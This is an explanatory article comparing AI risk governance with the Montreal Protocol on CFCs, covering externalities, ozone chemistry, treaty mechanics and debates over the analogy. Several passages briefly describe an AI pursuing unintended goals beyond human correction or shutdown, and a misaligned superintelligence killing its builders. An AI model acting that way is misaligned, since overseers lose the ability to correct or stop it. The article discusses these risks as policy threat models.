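# AI Risk Compared with CFCs and Other Industrial Harms: What Past Regulation of Private Firms Teaches

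## What CFCs did, and what is being compared with AI

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable industrial chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Manufacturers once used them in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and solvents. In 1987 governments agreed to limit CFC production in a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, and they later ended nearly all production. People who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) cite the treaty because profitable private companies made the chemicals while people all over the world bore the harm. Their critics answer that ozone was an unusually easy case, or that leaded petrol, asbestos and pollution taxes are better guides.

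### Externalities, and why competing firms go on causing them

An externality is a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it and profit from it. For example, a restaurant's kitchen fan may blow smoke and grease towards the flats upstairs, and the neighbours then keep their windows shut and repaint more often. Neither the owner nor the diners pay for the repainting, so the restaurant filters its smoke less than it would if they did. Economists also use the word for benefits to outsiders, as Chin (2025) notes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, but the disputes about CFCs and AI concern costs.

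The owner may regret the smoke and still keep producing it. Suppose ten similar restaurants on one street compete on price, and a filter would add 50 cents to the cost of a meal. An owner who is the only one to fit a filter must either charge more and lose diners to the other nine, or absorb the cost and earn less than they do. The air in the street improves by only about a tenth, and the other nine benefit without paying, which economists call free-riding. If a rule required all ten to fit filters, none would be at a disadvantage. The owner could therefore sincerely support the rule while refusing to fit a filter before the others do.

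Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe a similar pressure on AI developers, who compete to release systems and may do so before testing them adequately. They list this separately from corporate indifference, in which companies accept known risks when profits are at stake. The two can look alike from outside, but they need different remedies. A common rule solves most of the problem for a firm that rushes only because its competitors do. An indifferent firm will look for ways around the rule, so a regulator has to inspect it and punish violations.

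### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of the usual two. About 90% of it is in the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins roughly 10 kilometres up, where it shields the ground from the sun's ultraviolet radiation. According to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), more ultraviolet radiation at the surface means more skin cancer and cataracts, weaker immune systems, and damage to crops and ecosystems.

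CFCs reach the ozone layer because they are so unreactive near the ground, the same property that made them good refrigerants. NOAA's *How do emissions of halogen source gases lead to stratospheric ozone depletion?* sets out the steps:

1. The gases escape at the surface, for example from a spray can or a leaking air conditioner.
2. They accumulate in the lower atmosphere, since they hardly react there and do not dissolve readily in rain. Winds spread them around the globe.
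3. Air motions slowly carry them up into the stratosphere.
4. Ultraviolet radiation converts them there into other gases, some of which contain chlorine in a reactive form.
5. The reactive chlorine destroys ozone.
6. After several years, on average, the air sinks back to the lower atmosphere, where rain and snow wash the chlorine out.

The fifth step does so much damage because the chlorine survives it. At middle and tropical latitudes two reactions follow one another:

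Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom (Cl) reacts with an ozone molecule (O₃) to form chlorine monoxide (ClO) and ordinary oxygen (O₂). In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a single oxygen atom (O), forming another O₂ molecule and freeing the chlorine to repeat the cycle. NOAA's *What are the chlorine and bromine reactions that destroy stratospheric ozone?* reports that one chlorine atom destroys thousands of ozone molecules before it happens to react with another gas that interrupts the cycle, and many thousands during its whole stay in the stratosphere. A small quantity of CFCs can therefore do a lot of harm.

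Near the poles, single oxygen atoms are scarce in late winter, so a different cycle destroys most of the ozone. Reactions on the surfaces of high, very cold clouds produce large amounts of chlorine monoxide, whose molecules then react with each other. When sunlight returns, it splits the product and frees chlorine, which destroys more ozone. At its fastest, this cycle removes 2 to 3% of the polar ozone per day. This is why ozone loss is most severe over Antarctica, even though people released most of the CFCs thousands of kilometres away.

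The damage also outlasts the emissions. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) gives atmospheric lifetimes of 52 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12, the two most important CFCs. Governments ended nearly all legal production by 2010, yet the 2026 Antarctic ozone hole, enlarged by an unusually strong polar vortex, was the largest in a decade, and researchers expect recovery only by the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

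Scientists measure how much a chemical harms the ozone layer by its ozone-depleting potential (ODP), which is the amount of ozone a tonne of it destroys relative to a tonne of CFC-11. CFC-11 therefore has an ODP of 1. Willi and colleagues use ODPs of 0.86 for CFC-12 and 0.03 for HCFC-22, a related refrigerant that mostly breaks down before it reaches the stratosphere. Regulators could use this scale to add up different chemicals in one unit, but there is no agreed unit of this kind for the harms of AI.

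### What CFCs were for, who made them, and the dates

CFCs began as a safety improvement. Early refrigerators ran on ammonia, methyl chloride or sulfur dioxide, which are toxic and in some cases flammable. CFCs do not burn and have low toxicity. Manufacturers soon also used them to propel sprays, expand foam and dissolve grime. Willi and colleagues quote an estimate that the industry was worth $8 billion in the United States alone by the 1960s. In 1976, cosmetic and convenience sprays such as deodorant and hair spray accounted for about 58% of CFC sales. Developing countries accounted for less than 5% of use. The largest of the chemical companies that made CFCs was DuPont, in the United States.

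The main dates up to the treaty are these:

- **1920s:** Chemists develop the first CFCs.
- **June 1974:** Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland publish the hypothesis that CFCs rise to the stratosphere and destroy ozone there, which scientists and industry went on to dispute for years.
- **1978:** The United States bans CFCs in spray cans, apart from uses that it considers essential, such as medical ones.
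- **March 1985:** Governments adopt the Vienna Convention, a framework for research and later agreements that sets no limits on production.
- **May 1985:** Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin report the ozone hole over Antarctica, a large springtime loss that scientists had not expected.
- **16 September 1987:** Governments agree the Montreal Protocol.

### Which AI harm takes the place of ozone loss

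Ozone loss was one harm with one well-defined cause, while "AI risk" covers several harms. Writers who cite the ozone treaty do not all have the same harm in mind.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to hurt people, for instance to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. The harm occurs when a criminal misuses the company's product, whereas people who used hair spray containing CFCs damaged the ozone layer just by following the label. A government could deal with CFCs by restricting the product, but for AI misuse it must also consider who has access and for what purpose.

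Accidents happen without bad intent when complicated systems fail or interact in ways that their operators did not foresee. Loss of control occurs when an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop it. Many researchers use the term misalignment for the gap between the system's goals and the intended ones. Chin distinguishes a sudden loss of control, in which a single system far more capable than humans seizes power, from a gradual one, in which AI displaces workers across the economy until people lose their income and influence.

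Diffuse damage builds up from many ordinary uses. Grey and Segerie's "systemic" risks include mass unemployment, the concentration of power and AI-generated falsehoods flooding public debate. Others add the carbon emissions of data centres. This resembles ozone loss most closely in its mechanism, since the harm is noticeable only when many individual sales add up.

The categories of AI risk vary by author. Grey and Segerie divide them by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic effects, and treat accidents as worsening all three. Chin identifies six kinds of catastrophic risk, pairs each with a historical precedent, and classifies each by "reach", meaning whether the consequences stay mostly with those involved in the activity or spill over to others.

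| Risk in Chin's scheme | Historical precedent | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Anthrax attacks in the United States, 2001 | Internalized |
| Cyber offence | Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, 2010 | Internalized |
| Sudden loss of control | Military coup in Chile, 1973 | Internalized |
| Gradual loss of control | "Flash crash" of the US stock market, 2010 | Internalized |
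| Environmental damage | CFCs and the ozone layer | Externalized |
| Geopolitical conflict | The Cold War | Externalized |

CFCs appear in this scheme only as a precedent for environmental harm to bystanders. Data centres use a great deal of energy, some of it from carbon-intensive sources, and the emissions affect people who have no part in making or using AI. Chin cites a report that the 200 leading digital companies produce 0.8% of global energy-related emissions, a significant proportion of it from data centres. The hazard does not depend on what the models can do, so Chin proposes more efficient training, clean energy and carbon removal. The paper thus supports a comparison between CFCs and the carbon footprint of AI, but a further argument is needed to use the ozone treaty as a model for preventing engineered pandemics or an AI takeover.

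Part of that argument is easy to make, because the gravest risks are hard to describe as "internalized." The victims of a released pathogen would mostly be people who neither built the model nor used it. Their deaths would be an externality under the definition above, and so would the consequences of losing control of a system. This would be true even though the developer's own staff would suffer too, just as ozone damage was an externality even though chemical company executives were also exposed to it. But the harm would arise differently than it did with CFCs. Every tonne of CFCs that escaped added to the damage by an amount scientists could calculate, whereas a dangerous AI model might do no harm in a million uses and enormous harm in one.

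Authors also differ on scale. Chin uses "catastrophic" for harm starting at roughly several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Grey and Segerie reserve the word for events that affect about a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people today, and use a higher category, "existential", for risks from which humanity could never recover. The ozone precedent is less useful for existential risks, because governments tightened the Montreal Protocol several times as they learned more, and an irrecoverable event would not allow such correction.

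### How to test an argument from analogy

Arguing from precedent means inferring that the present case can end as an earlier one did because the two share certain features. However many features the cases share, the inference holds only if those features helped cause the earlier outcome.

The larger literature comparing AI with nuclear weapons shows how this works in practice. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works usually justify the comparison by pointing out that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, affect the balance of power and could cause global harm. Critics reply that AI is software and not a physical material, that it advances much faster, that private companies lead its development, and that governments do not agree about its dangers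 as they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

A list of similarities and differences between two cases is of little use without knowing which of them caused the outcome. Two attempts at nuclear control illustrate this. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the United Nations in 1946, would have placed dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, and it failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, succeeded to a considerable extent. Nuclear weapons could destroy cities in both years, so the danger alone cannot have produced the agreement. One study in Hatz's review, by Boudreaux and colleagues, attributes the difference to the superpowers' interests: the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as a device to preserve American dominance, but by 1968 each side was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep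 more states from acquiring the bomb. If that is right, supporters of an AI treaty gain little from the fact that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons. They would have to show that the leading states have a similar common interest.

Some proposals call for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Inspection is feasible because nuclear material is physical and detectable, unlike software. Some supporters therefore focus on the specialised chips that train advanced models, which are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. This makes the analogy better but still imperfect, because chips emit no radiation that would reveal them, and once a developer has released a trained model, others can copy it without repeating the training.

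Hatz points out that a precedent can be useful without close similarity. It can supply concepts, serve as a warning against approaches that will not work, or make an ambitious proposal thinkable. When a precedent serves as a warning, the differences are often the useful part. Only the direct transfer of a policy requires a close match. The Montreal Protocol does show that governments have sometimes restricted a profitable industry worldwide, but this is a modest claim. Anyone who argues that a similar treaty would work for AI is claiming much more and has to meet the causal test.

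It is difficult to establish what caused an outcome from a single case, as several of the works in Hatz's review concede about nuclear history, because nobody can rerun events with one factor changed. For ozone, atmospheric models can estimate what would have happened without the treaty, and the studies that Willi and colleagues cite find severe depletion across the globe by the middle of this century. But no such model exists for the diplomacy, so we can't estimate in the same way whether governments would have signed if replacing CFCs had been much more expensive.

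Comparisons within the ozone story are more informative. After the 1974 warning, Canada, the United States and a few Nordic countries stopped using CFCs as propellants in spray cans. Most other countries did not, and even those that did left CFCs in refrigerators and foam. The chemicals and the threat to the ozone layer were the same in each case, so the threat alone cannot explain why governments acted in some cases and not in others. Alternatives for spray cans were already available, and American consumers had begun to boycott CFC sprays. Either fact might explain part of the difference, and the two have different implications for AI.

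## How the Montreal Protocol ended CFC production

In the 1970s a few countries banned CFCs, but only in spray cans. The Montreal Protocol instead limits the total quantity of CFCs that each country produces and consumes. Each government decides which uses to give up and whether to use quotas, taxes or bans. In 1987 governments committed only to halving CFCs. They ended production altogether because the treaty also gave them a quick way to tighten the limits, which they began to use within three years.

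### The freeze and the first cuts

The treaty came into force on 1 January 1989, according to PacLII's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), a copy of the original text in a Pacific treaty series. It covered two groups of chemicals: five CFCs, and three halons, which are fire-extinguishing chemicals that contain bromine. For halons, governments agreed only to a freeze from 1992. The CFC limits came in three steps, each a share of what the country itself had produced and consumed in 1986:

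| Starting date | Limit, as a share of the 1986 level |
|---|---|
| 1 July 1989 | 100% |
| 1 July 1993 | 80% |
| 1 July 1998 | 50% |

Because 1986 was already over when governments signed, no country could win a larger allowance by raising its output before the limits began.

The Montreal Protocol set separate limits on production and consumption. Under *Article 2A*, which covers CFCs, production in the freeze year could exceed the 1986 level by up to 10%, according to the Ozone Secretariat's text. Producers could use this margin only to supply the basic domestic needs of developing countries or to take over part of another country's allowance. Without this margin, developing countries that bought their CFCs abroad might have lost their supply long before their own limits began.

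Negotiators also made the last step, the 50% cut, hard to cancel. It would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of the parties' consumption, decided otherwise. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* allows parties to take stricter measures than it requires, so governments could also make cuts faster.

### How to calculate a country's consumption

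"Consumption" has a special meaning in the treaty. It is a country's production plus its imports minus its exports, with each chemical weighted by its ozone-depleting potential (ODP):

Consumption = sum over all chemicals in the group of ODP × (production + imports − exports)

The protocol's definition of production excludes CFCs that are destroyed by an approved technology or used entirely as feedstock (raw material for making another chemical). It also excludes recycled CFCs.

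This formula measures how much of a chemical reaches a country's market, not how much escapes into the air. CFC-12 sealed inside a new refrigerator counts as consumed in the year a factory made the chemical, though it may leak out 20 years later. Officials therefore need figures only from a few chemical plants and from customs posts, and don't have to measure leaks from millions of appliances.

CFC-11 has an ODP of 1.0, and CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronic parts, has an ODP of 0.8. Suppose a country had the following figures in 1986, in thousands of tonnes (kt).

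| | CFC-11 | CFC-113 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 100 kt | 50 kt | 140 ODP-kt |
| Imports | 10 kt | 0 | 10 ODP-kt |
| Exports | 30 kt | 0 | 30 ODP-kt |
| Consumption | 80 kt | 50 kt | 120 ODP-kt |

CFC-11 adds 80 × 1.0 = 80 ODP-kt to the country's consumption and CFC-113 adds 50 × 0.8 = 40 ODP-kt, for a total of 120 ODP-kt. When the 50% limit takes effect, the country must cut consumption to 60 ODP-kt and production to 70 ODP-kt.

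If its electronics industry has no good replacement for CFC-113 yet, the country can keep making all 50 kt and cut only CFC-11. It could make 30 kt of CFC-11 instead of 100, still import 10 kt, and export 20 kt instead of 30. That leaves 20 kt of CFC-11 for the home market. Consumption is then 20 + 40 = 60 ODP-kt, and production is 30 + 40 = 70 ODP-kt, so the country meets both limits.

The example also shows why one limit would not have been enough. With a limit on consumption alone, the country could have halved its calculated consumption by raising exports from 30 kt to 90 kt, while still making 100 kt of CFC-11. With a limit on production alone, it could have closed its factories and imported the CFC-11 it no longer made.

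Weighting by ODP let each country start with the uses that were cheapest to replace, and the ozone layer benefited about equally whichever chemical the country chose. However, countries could not offset one group of chemicals against the other by, for example, making extra cuts in CFCs in order to produce more halons. The weights also measured only harm to ozone, so a replacement that did no such harm counted as zero however strongly it warmed the climate. Governments had to deal with that omission three decades later.

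### How governments tighten the limits

One of the two ways to change the treaty is an adjustment, which alters the limits or deadlines for chemicals the treaty already covers. The parties try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority can adopt an adjustment as a last resort. Since the London Amendment, that majority has had to include most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. An adjustment needs no parliament's approval and binds every party, including any that voted against it, about six months after the United Nations sends out formal notice.

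An amendment adds something new, such as another family of chemicals or a new institution. It comes into force only after enough countries ratify it, and it binds only the countries that do. Ratification usually requires a vote in the national legislature.

The parties used both methods at their meeting in London in June 1990. They adopted the adjustments on 29 June, which came into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's compendium of treaties. The amendment came into force later, in August 1992. Because the treaty already limited CFCs, the parties could respond to new evidence about them in months, whereas governments had needed more than two years after the 1985 framework convention to agree on the first limits.

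That evidence comes mainly from expert panels. Article 6 requires the parties to review the limits at least every four years on the basis of expert assessments, which three panels now prepare. The Scientific Assessment Panel reports on the state of the ozone layer and the gases that affect it. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies how ozone loss affects health, crops and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), whose members include engineers from the industries concerned, reports on which uses have workable alternatives and what these cost. Governments make the final decisions, but a delegation that claims its industry cannot manage without a chemical has to contend with a published report by specialists in that industry.

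Part of the newest *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* appeared in 2026. According to NOAA's introduction, hundreds of scientists contributed, and the full report was due at the end of that year. The assessment also considers how spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet would affect ozone, a subject that hardly concerned the negotiators of 1987.

The early assessments showed that chlorine would keep building up in the stratosphere even if CFC production were halved, because CFCs leave the air so slowly. The parties therefore agreed in London to end CFC production in developed countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in November 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

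| Meeting | Limits on CFCs in developed countries, as a share of 1986 levels |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 80% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |

Both meetings also widened the list of chemicals. The London amendment added ten further CFCs and two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. The Copenhagen amendment added methyl bromide, a pesticide, and the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry was adopting to replace CFCs. HCFCs also damage ozone, though much less than CFCs do. The parties accepted them as a temporary solution and gave developed countries until 2030 to stop consuming them. A further adjustment in 2007 shortened the HCFC timetable.

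A complete ban had to allow for the few uses that nothing could replace. In Copenhagen the parties agreed that a use is essential only if health, safety or the functioning of society depends on it and no technically and economically feasible alternative is available. Convenience or the cost of changing equipment is not enough. A government that wants an exemption nominates the use and the quantity. TEAP checks, among other things, whether existing stocks or recycled material could meet the need, and the parties then approve a set quantity for set years.

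The best-known exemption was for asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to propel the medicine. Manufacturers had to find a propellant that was safe to breathe and then retest each product, which took many years. Most chose hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but warm the climate, so they now have to find another replacement. The exemption procedure allowed more time for small uses where CFCs were hard to replace, without delaying the ban for other users.

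### Later deadlines and money for developing countries

In 1987 developing countries used few CFCs per person, but many expected their people to buy refrigerators in the following decades. Article 5 of the treaty gives developing countries more time, originally an extra ten years for each step, if their annual consumption was below 0.3 kilograms per person when the treaty came into force for them.

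Under the final schedule, these countries froze CFC consumption in 1999, halved it by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and ended it in 2010. Their baseline was also more recent than 1986. For the production of CFCs and halons, *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* sets it at the country's average for 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever is lower. A country could therefore industrialise for some years before its baseline was set, but one that had expanded production very fast could not count all of the increase.

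Developing countries needed money for new machinery as well as a later deadline, so in London the parties created the Multilateral Fund. Through it, richer countries pay the "incremental" costs of complying, which are the extra expenses that a developing country has only because of the treaty. If a factory would have spent $2 million on a production line for refrigerators with CFCs, and a line for refrigerators without them costs $2.6 million, the fund can pay the $600,000 difference, minus any savings from the new line.

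An executive committee with equal numbers of members from developing and developed countries approves the projects. Three UN agencies, the World Bank and some national aid agencies carry them out, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch*. The fund also pays for the ozone offices that collect data and issue import licences in developing countries. Without these offices, many governments could not have said how much they consumed of ozone-depleting chemicals.

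Donors agree on the fund's budget every three years, and the latest negotiation was difficult. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that TEAP had estimated developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. The parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, from 2 to 7 November 2026 and agreed on $695 million. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, $360 million of this is new contributions and $335 million is left over from earlier years.

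The total is little more than half the lower estimate. It is also well below the record $965 million for the previous three years, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The Secretariat describes the money as adequate and points to the unspent balance. The fund still pays for conversions 36 years after its creation, though donors have become less generous just as the treaty has taken on a larger task.

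### Countries that stay out, and countries that miss their targets

Governments that joined agreed to restrict trade with those that did not. From 1990 they banned imports of CFCs from non-parties, and from 1993 they banned exports to them. They later extended the import ban to products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. The formula for calculating a country's consumption reinforced the rule, because from 1993 a country could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. A non-party could avoid the restrictions by showing that it was obeying the treaty's limits. These measures made it less attractive to stay out and supply the market that others had given up. All 198 eligible parties, 197 states and the European Union, have now joined the original treaty.

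For members that miss their targets, the parties drew up a non-compliance procedure, which they adopted in provisional form in 1990 and in its lasting form in 1992. It works as follows:

1. Every year each government reports its production, imports and exports to the Ozone Secretariat.
2. A case begins when the Secretariat notices a problem in the figures, when another party complains, or when a government admits that it cannot comply.
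3. The Implementation Committee, with ten member countries from the five UN regions, examines the case and seeks a solution with the government concerned, usually a plan with yearly targets.
4. The full meeting of the parties decides on the committee's recommendation. It can offer help, issue a caution, or suspend the country's rights under the treaty, including its rights to trade in the chemicals and to receive money from the fund.

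Most cases end with a plan and assistance. This suits a country that has fallen behind because it lacks trained customs officers better than one that is cheating. The reports in the first step come from the governments themselves, so it took air measurements to reveal illegal CFC-11 production in the 2010s. The procedure is in regular use. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), which covers UN environmental talks, counted nine decisions under it at the parties' meeting in November 2025.

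A dispute over who should represent Eastern Europe on the committee held up the 2025 meeting, according to IISD, the research institute that publishes the bulletin. The parties called an extraordinary meeting in July 2026 to settle the dispute, and the Ozone Secretariat warned beforehand that they might have to vote for the first time in the treaty's history. Although the treaty has always allowed majority decisions on adjustments, governments have tightened it by consensus for nearly 40 years.

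### The Kigali Amendment and the replacements that warmed the climate

HFCs contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone, so companies adopted them in place of CFCs and HCFCs. But many HFCs trap hundreds or thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15% a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), partly because the treaty was removing the alternatives and partly because more people were buying air conditioners.

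In 2009, the island states of Micronesia and Mauritius proposed that the parties regulate HFCs under the ozone treaty. HFCs do not harm ozone, so it was not obvious that the parties could do this. The legal argument that prevailed was based on the Vienna Convention, the 1985 framework agreement, which obliges governments to protect people and the environment from harmful effects of changes in the ozone layer, including changes in climate. There were also practical reasons to use the ozone treaty: substitutes existed for many uses, and the parties already had a system for limiting the production of industrial gases, whereas the UN climate agreements cover emissions from every source.

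The parties negotiated the Kigali Amendment for seven years and adopted it in October 2016, at the end of an all-night session. The official text in the UK government's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) shows that they followed the amendment procedure, so each country has to ratify the change before it is bound. The amendment came into force in 2019, and allAfrica reports that 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it by mid-November 2026.

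Governments kept the old formula but changed the weights, so that each HFC now counts according to how much a tonne of it warms the climate over a century relative to a tonne of carbon dioxide. A tonne of HFC-134a, common in car air conditioners, counts as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a tonne of HFC-32, a newer refrigerant, counts as 675. A manufacturer able to switch from HFC-134a to HFC-32 can therefore cut its measured HFC consumption by more than half without using less refrigerant.

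| Countries | Limits begin | Final cut from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| India, the Gulf states and some others | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

The schedule is gradual. India, which is in the later group, has to freeze its HFCs in 2028 and make a first cut of only 10% in 2032, according to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026). No country has to reach zero, so this is a "phase-down", not a phase-out. The Secretariat reports that almost all parties have met their first targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. That is encouraging, but one year's fall is a short record for a programme that runs to 2047.

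### Measured and modelled results

The Secretariat says that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Figures like this depend on the production and consumption data that governments report. They are good evidence about legal manufacture, which used to take place in a small number of factories, but they do not cover smuggled goods, feedstock, or the CFCs already in the air or still inside old foam and refrigerators.

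Atmospheric measurements show a slower improvement. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone-depleting substances in the stratosphere above Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole. This decline is the best direct evidence that the cuts were real, because air samples do not depend on governments' honesty.

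The size of the ozone hole is harder to interpret because it also depends on the weather. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tonnes on 29 September, compared with an average peak of 50.1 million tonnes between 1990 and 2010. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, although the amount of chlorine in the stratosphere had barely changed. Scientists therefore compare each hole with the one that the same weather would have produced at the chemical levels of 2000. The Pulse of NH quotes the NASA researcher Paul Newman as saying that the 2026 hole, which reached 10.5 million square miles, could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger at those levels.

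Researchers use computer models of the atmosphere to estimate when the ozone layer will recover. They assume that countries keep to current policies, calculate how fast the remaining chlorine and bromine will disappear, and find the year when ozone returns to its 1980 level, before the hole appeared. The 2022 UN assessment gave about 2066 for the Antarctic, 2045 for the Arctic and 2040 for the rest of the world.

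Those dates may be too early. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research finding that rising emissions from feedstock chemicals and debris from spacecraft could together delay recovery by up to a decade. The parties exempted feedstock in the 1990 London amendment because factories turn nearly all of it into other substances. The small amount that leaks has become important now that other sources have nearly gone. The parties discussed feedstock in November 2025 but could not agree on what to do.

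Van Dijk and colleagues (2013), in *Skin Cancer Risks Avoided by the Montreal Protocol*, estimated that by 2030 the treaty would prevent about 2 million cases of skin cancer a year worldwide, 14% of the total. Because prevented cases cannot be counted directly, they compared two modelled worlds, one in which countries comply with the treaty and one in which CFC use keeps growing. They calculated the ultraviolet radiation at the ground in each and applied the known relation between exposure and skin cancer. The result depends on how fast CFC use would have grown and on people in both worlds spending the same time in the sun. Without the treaty, many people would in practice have covered up or stayed indoors, which would have reduced the number of cancers but been a burden in itself.

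Estimates of avoided warming also depend on what would have happened without the treaty. CFCs are strong greenhouse gases, so the original treaty slowed climate change, though that was not its purpose. The 2022 assessment estimated that it would avoid roughly 0.5 to 1°C of warming by the middle of this century, compared with a world in which production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3 to 3.5% every year. That comparison is extreme, because some governments and consumers would surely have cut back without a treaty as the damage became obvious. Assuming slower growth would give a smaller estimate of the benefit.

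Estimates of the Kigali Amendment's benefits assume that without it, HFC emissions would almost triple, from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. The Secretariat expects the amendment to avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100, while The Indian Express gives a range of 0.3 to 0.5°C for 2100. Nearly all of this benefit lies in the future and depends on countries completing the cuts.

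The Montreal Protocol also requires governments to report accurately. Air measurements indicate that emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas formed as a by-product of making HCFC-22, are higher than governments declare. At the Kigali meeting in November 2026, the parties asked their scientists for further analysis and encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily. They could not agree on terms for new monitoring stations in regions that have few, or on stronger measures against illegal trade.

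## The case for and against the ozone treaty as a model for AI

Some people who want a treaty on AI cite the Montreal Protocol only to show that governments can restrict a profitable technology worldwide, while others want to copy particular parts of it. Most critics of the comparison also admire the treaty, but doubt that the conditions that made it possible exist for AI.

### What supporters see in the ozone story

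In 2025 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, discussed the comparison in *The Crisis That United Humanity*, an episode of the podcast *Your Undivided Attention*. Their guest was Susan Solomon, an atmospheric scientist who went to Antarctica in the 1980s to find out why the ozone hole had appeared. Harris and Raskin argue that AI developers are in the same trap as the CFC makers, because a company that slows down alone loses to one that does not. If everyone then believes the outcome is inevitable, they argue, nobody looks for another way. They value the ozone treaty mainly as a counterexample to that belief.

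Solomon estimates that about a dozen companies made CFCs, mostly in the United States, Europe and Japan. They were powerful, but governments knew who they were and could negotiate with all of them. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, also comes from a few companies, because training it takes huge numbers of specialised chips. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) cites the researcher Lennart Heim's estimate that fewer than 100 organisations worldwide, and probably about 30, could assemble enough chips.

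Supporters also stress that ozone loss threatened every country, whatever its own factories did, and they say the same of losing control of AI. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), he argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its builders along with everyone else, whereas a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over rivals. If leaders believed this, each country would have a selfish reason to hold back. The argument does not cover misuse, though, because a government that wants AI for cyberattacks and expects to keep control of it still sees an advantage in building it.

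The warning about CFCs came 13 years before the treaty. Scientists first expected a small loss of ozone, about 5% over a century by Solomon's account, then found that half the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing. Supporters of the treaty as a model think AI has also had an early warning, from people inside the companies. *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, a 2026 Common Dreams opinion piece, quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Unlike the ozone loss, which scientists measured, this figure is a personal judgement.

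Solomon thinks people expect too much of a first agreement. She describes the 1987 treaty as little more than a freeze on production with a hope of cuts later, though it also scheduled the 50% cut. Once the treaty existed, engineers from different companies began to discuss replacements with one another, and within three years the industry was ready to go further. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* counts five amendments to the treaty between 1990 and 2016.

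Membership also started small, with only about 25 countries joining at first, according to Solomon. The Center for Humane Technology, in its summary of the episode, wrongly claims that all 198 members came together in Montreal in 1987. Solomon's account also suits the argument better, because it means that supporters of an AI treaty need not wait for every government to agree.

Solomon explains the public's role by saying that the problem was personal, perceptible and practical to solve. People feared skin cancer, they could see the measurements of falling ozone, and other chemicals could replace CFCs. The podcast's hosts suggest that chatbots sold as companions could make the risks of AI personal too, because many people have friends or relatives who use these chatbots. But anger about companion chatbots might lead to a law on them that does nothing about engineered pathogens or loss of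 control. Concern about spray cans was better targeted, because the cans released the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

### Proposals that draw on the treaty

Scher uses the precedent most cautiously. His draft treaty would ban the largest training runs, put AI chips under international monitoring and prohibit research that makes AI more capable. He looks for precedents for these measures in nuclear arms control, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol. He claims that the treaty's elements have been "done before to some extent", but warns his audience not to conclude that such a treaty would be normal or easy. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, similarly appeal to past efforts against nuclear weapons and infectious diseases.

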